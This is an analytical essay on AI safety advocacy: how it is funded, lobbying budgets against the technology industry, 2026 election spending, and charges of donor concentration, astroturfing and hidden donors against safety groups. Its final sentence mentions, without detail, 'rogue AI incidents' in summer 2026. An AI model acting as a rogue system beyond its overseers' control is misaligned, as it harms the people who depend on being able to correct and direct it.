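Far more grant money goes to research than to lobbying. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, and $36.6 million to Redwood Research. The donation appeal reports that a search of Coefficient Giving's grants database turned up one notable grant to a 501(c)(4): $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimated that direct advocacy receives about $20 million of the $800 million or so that funders spend on AI safety each year. That is 2.5%, but the estimate has a range of 1% to 15% because many grants are private.

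The tax rules explain part of this gap, since private foundations cannot easily pay for lobbying. But one donor who follows the field closely says that charities doing advocacy, such as Palisade Research, are short of money too, because most big funders dislike advocacy about extreme risks.

The donation appeal also compared lobbying budgets, setting more than $100 million from "the AI industry" in 2025 against $310,000 from "the biggest AI safety c4," the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Both figures are misleading. The industry figure matches the Sludge (2026) total for 11 Big Tech companies, which covers all their lobbying, not only on AI.

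Americans for Responsible Innovation, another safety group, spent more on lobbying than the Action Fund. In a federal filing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 of lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. In early 2026, Legis1, a service that tracks Congress and lobbying, put the group's total since April 2024 at $2.81 million. If that total runs to the end of 2025, and the group spent about as much in each of the other two quarters it covers in 2024 as in the third, then it spent about $2.1 million in 2025. The total might count payments to outside lobbying firms twice, because both the group and the firms report them. Subtracting all $980,000 that Legis1 lists for those firms still leaves more than $1 million a year, over three times the Action Fund's figure.

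The table gives the corrected comparison. Its figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

| Who lobbied | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eleven large technology companies, on all issues | More than $105 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About $2.1 million (estimate) |
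| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 |

Safety groups were thus not hopelessly behind the specialist AI companies in 2025, but far behind the technology industry as a whole. The companies have since pulled further ahead. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025. But its lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards, among other things, so some of that money may have helped the safety groups' causes.

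Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. AI was a small part of the job for many of them, so these counts can overstate how much lobbying is about AI.

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, also has a lobbying arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Legis1 found two reports from the fund for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 and naming the same outside firm. The reports might cover the same $110,000, and neither names an issue, so it is unclear whether any of the money went to lobbying on AI.

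### Two groups built to lobby

The Center for AI Policy, which lasted about two years, wanted Congress to license the most powerful AI models, require independent audits, and give the government emergency powers. Its staff of ten held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. One change expanded the powers of a safety office. Legis1 puts the group's lobbying spending at $531,720 from 2024 to mid-2025. Congress did not pass its licensing plan, and a former employee concedes that nobody really knows what the group achieved.

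It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The employee blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, but also describes a group that hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members amid disagreements over strategy. A funder could have turned the group down for those reasons alone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation took a broader approach. It works on present harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones and has its own policy researchers. The lobbyists in its 2024 filing included a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former senior counselor at the White House budget office. Its most important fight has been over preemption, the attempt to override state AI laws with federal law.

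In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a long ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, H.R. 1. Minkin, writing for the reform group Issue One, found that eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying across all issues in those months. The Senate then struck the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Legis1 lists H.R. 1 among the measures that Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied on. The group also helped organize a letter against the ban from 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*.

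The group can take credit for the letter, which showed senators that Republicans in the states also opposed the ban, but not for the vote. The ban's opponents ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene to Elizabeth Warren, and many had their own reasons. Leicht thinks the fight was much closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. If he is right, a well-placed letter could have mattered, but nobody has shown that this one changed a senator's mind. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, but the idea was back in draft bills the next year.

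The survival of Americans for Responsible Innovation is better evidence of what funders prefer than of what persuades Congress. It had about five times as much to spend on lobbying as the Center for AI Policy, and it had the $3 million grant from the field's largest funder, which made no public grant to the Center. The difference in the two groups' outcomes is therefore weak evidence that moderate lobbying works and radical lobbying fails.

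### Election spending in 2026

Both sides also spent on the midterms. Leading the Future, a super PAC that venture capitalists and technology executives set up to oppose strict AI rules, raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to Leading the Future (2026). It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs, supports AI safety rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that it had received $20 million from Anthropic by the summer, and that its main super PAC raised another $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. The totals are not quite comparable, because a 501(c)(4) cannot make campaigning its primary activity. Either network's win-loss record would be a poor measure of its influence,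 especially if one party gains nationally. In a Democratic wave, for example, a group that backed many Democrats would look effective whether or not its advertising moved any votes. Primaries are a better test, since a national swing between the parties does not decide them, but even there a group can improve its record by backing candidates who were already ahead.

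## What lobbying does to a safety group's credibility

Lobbyists have little influence over legislators who suspect that their advice serves somebody else. Critics accuse AI safety groups of depending on a few donors, seeking rules that help Anthropic, disguising who starts their public campaigns, and hiding who pays for their election work. Some of these charges have much stronger evidence behind them than others.

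### A few donors behind many groups

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and, in spring 2023, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation. A senator's office that consulted a Horizon fellow, a CSET expert and a RAND analyst might have taken their opinions as independent, although Open Philanthropy funded all three organizations.

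Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. RAND and CSET said that funders had no say in their conclusions, and critics have not shown otherwise. But a funder that picks people who already agree with it doesn't need to change their conclusions. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its concern about global catastrophes, but also said they need not hold any particular worldview. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which would have been little burden to the program.

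The accusation has since become a slogan. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." An effective altruist laughed at the related idea that the movement is a cult, telling Fortune that a cult saving 50,000 lives a year would be an odd one (Roytburg, 2025). *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar case the same week against groups that publish warnings about AI.

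Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign of attacks began. Forlini also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll did not ask whether people trusted safety groups, though, and a person can fear AI and still dislike the people who warn about it.

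### Rules that suit Anthropic

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Critics infer that the groups Open Philanthropy funds want rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

Licensing is the proposal that best fits this theory. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies," because few companies could meet its requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not their smaller competitors. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder,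 opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners."

Who is right depends on the rule. A license that every developer needed before training a model would favor companies with large legal departments. SB 53 puts more of the burden on large companies, since its most extensive requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic could still gain from such a law if it already did most of what the law required and its competitors did not, but only until they caught up.

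Some safety groups are also openly hostile to Anthropic, which makes it hard to see them as fronts for the company. In November 2026, days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation." Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two other safety organizations, also signed it.

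The theory fits Public First Action better. Anthropic (2026) doubled its support for the group to $40 million in July and said that the money could not be used to influence elections. Critics of the industry also worry about such ties. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Washington Post that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" to propose rules that would really hurt them (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this view, the groups' ties to Anthropic lead them to ask for too little.

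### Campaigns that hide their organizers

Astroturfing means passing off an organized campaign as a spontaneous public movement. The best-documented accusation of astroturfing against a safety group concerns Humans First, which began in early 2026 as a nonpartisan movement to give ordinary people a say over AI. It held town halls with speakers from the left and from Trump's base. In March, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel alleged in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that it was a fake grassroots group that staff at the Center for AI Safety had built to win over conservatives. Sacks shared the article in a post with over 21 million views.

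Schachtel was right about who founded Humans First. Oliver Zhang, the Center for AI Safety's managing director, and a colleague incorporated it in January, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Schachtel was also roughly right about the center's funding from Coefficient Giving, which he put at more than $12 million and Transformer puts at more than $10.5 million by early 2024. But this money went to the center as a whole, and nobody has shown that any of it reached Humans First.

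Whether the group hid its origins is less clear. Schachtel says its website did not mention the founders. But on the day Sacks shared the article, a Humans First organizer at a New York town hall told a Spitfire News reporter that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group. Another account of the evening, NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, adds that the group had started with a loan it would repay from donations. So the organizers answered honestly when reporters asked, but someone who found the group online would probably not have known about its origins. Months later the loan was still outstanding, and the group's chair, Amy Kremer, would not tell Transformer how large it was.

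The Dossier's least supported claim is that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle." The group backed a Florida bill that would require parental consent for a child to open a companion chatbot account. It also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic. The Dossier cites no provision that would restrict political speech. Schachtel described Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's podcast, as a recruit brought in for appearances. Allen told NBC News that he had been working on the subject for years and had not been "head-hunted and stooged." Schachtel now advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump AI group that does not name its own donors.

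The accusation still did damage. The Center for AI Safety had helped to start Humans First as a movement for everyone, but in April the group became a purely conservative organization under Kremer, who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that a joint movement of left and right "just wasn't going to work," but in Transformer's view the criticism played a significant part. Allen left, but conservative critics kept attacking the group. By October it was promoting an "America First AI Policy," according to Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026).

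Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both worked on SB 53, have left themselves open to a similar complaint. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that they run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety from offices in Washington and San Francisco. Hiring lobbyists is a normal part of backing a bill, though the article makes much of the two groups doing so in Nebraska days before a Republican introduced a bill they supported. Both groups say they work with either party, and the Secure AI Project adds that elected officials often approach it first. Neither answer addresses the Tennessee group's name, which could lead a voter to think local people had started it.

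### Donors nobody can name

A super PAC can avoid naming the people behind its money if a 501(c)(4) collects the money first, because the super PAC then reports only the 501(c)(4). Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its three super PACs in this way by April 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, whose gift could not be used for elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors the public cannot identify.

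The sums have grown since. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group sent nearly $10 million more in the second quarter to the super PAC that backs Democrats. At the end of June its organizers said they had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so up to $60 million came from others. The group's spokesperson did not answer when Transformer asked how much of the group's money could go to elections, according to *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

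Its main opponent, Leading the Future, named its donors, including Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is not fully open either, because it funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, that probably has other, unnamed donors. But voters can look up the donors behind Leading the Future's own election spending.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the Public First network, told Transformer that its use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard." He is right, and the practice is legal, but that is a poor defense for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. Disclosure also exposes donors to pressure that they might wish to avoid and could escape by staying anonymous. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation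 to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to his support for it.

This is the best supported of the four charges and the easiest to fix, since a 501(c)(4) can publish its donors' names if they consent. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticized the safety side's biggest election group by name, which counts against the idea that safety money buys silence.

### Does staying out of lobbying protect a group?

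The groups that Politico examined in 2023 were mostly think tanks and a fellowship program. In September 2026, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* criticized METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because its chief executive had advocated open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither criticism concerns the quality of METR's tests.

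Research groups can therefore be attacked too, though some of those examples are less clear-cut than they seem. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He said it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet." RAND explained that the document was not final. Still, a registered lobbyist promoting the same proposal would have left a public record, so a reporter would have had less to expose. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, objected to Open Philanthropy's network partly because "it's all kind of hidden." His objection supports lobbying openly, and it applies equally to lobbyists who hide their donors.

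In September 2025, Leicht argued that a popular movement would hurt expert advocates in two ways. Officials who know little about AI safety would judge the whole field by its most visible protesters, and they would start to doubt public support that was real. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws because senators believed ordinary voters opposed it. He also thinks the ban's supporters could have dismissed those voters if safety groups had spent the previous months organizing them.

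Within weeks of Humans First's launch, opponents had traced it to its founders and dismissed it as astroturf, even though many of the people at its events had come of their own accord. Most of the demonstrators Transformer spoke to at a New Jersey protest against a data center knew little about Humans First beyond the name. Violence is another danger. In 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers."

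The opposing evidence comes mostly from other causes. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and that moderate groups then made progress on it. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the group's report on AI, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a radical wing can also harm a movement, particularly if it turns violent. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only if outsiders can tell the two apart, and he doubts that they can when both take money from the same funders. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, thinks the bigger mistake is to underfund grassroots groups when there may be little time left to slow AI down.

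Leicht instead favors narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, with its young activists. Seven months later, the Washington Examiner was presenting Encode as a tool of liberal donors. A narrower group may give its opponents less material, but they will still use whatever they find against it.

### Does advocacy cost scientists the public's trust?

Researchers have tested how advocacy affects the credibility of scientists, but not of AI safety groups. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six, including one urging limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility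 fell only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the statements.

He endorsed a specific policy in both of the last two cases, so endorsing a policy cannot have been the whole problem. The choice of policy seems to have mattered more. A safety group might lose no credibility with the public by asking for incident reports, but it might lose a good deal by asking for something people find strange or frightening. However, the experiment measured the reaction to a single statement, and a group that lobbies for years might slowly come to look like any other interest group.

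Supporting a candidate is riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some of 4,260 Americans, chosen at random, that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Among Trump supporters, trust in the journal fell sharply, and requests for its articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the news changed opinions of the candidates little.

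A bill can win support from both parties, as SB 53 did in its first Senate vote, but a group that endorses a candidate takes sides against the other candidate's voters. Tax law allows charities to do some lobbying but bars them from endorsing candidates. Other kinds of safety groups do back candidates. Shortly before the 2026 election, the Public First network gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to a Republican legislator's campaign days before he introduced a bill Encode supported. Both gifts may have gone to politicians who already agreed with the donors, but they make it easier to accuse safety groups of paying for legislation.

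In principle, much of the public accepts scientists who take positions. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that 52% thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking. Only 23% thought scientists should not actively advocate for specific policies. These opinions are about scientists in general, and respondents may not have been picturing a lobbyist from an AI nonprofit.

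No published experiment seems to have tested how legislative staff, the people lobbyists meet, react when a safety group starts to lobby. Aides see the same lobbyists repeatedly, can check what they say, and expect them to want something. They might therefore mind advocacy less than the public does, and mind a misleading briefing or a hidden donor much more. Aides also work for legislators, who may avoid a useful group if their party's leaders have denounced its funders.

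The available evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior Trump administration officials were watching where safety groups got their money and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's big funders. He named no officials. On the other hand, the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, said in September 2026 that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. A month later, according to Hashim and Irwin, a new federal task force on AI assigned him to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Safety groups had lobbied for incident reporting since SB 1047, but that summer's rogue AI incidents probably did more to bring it about.
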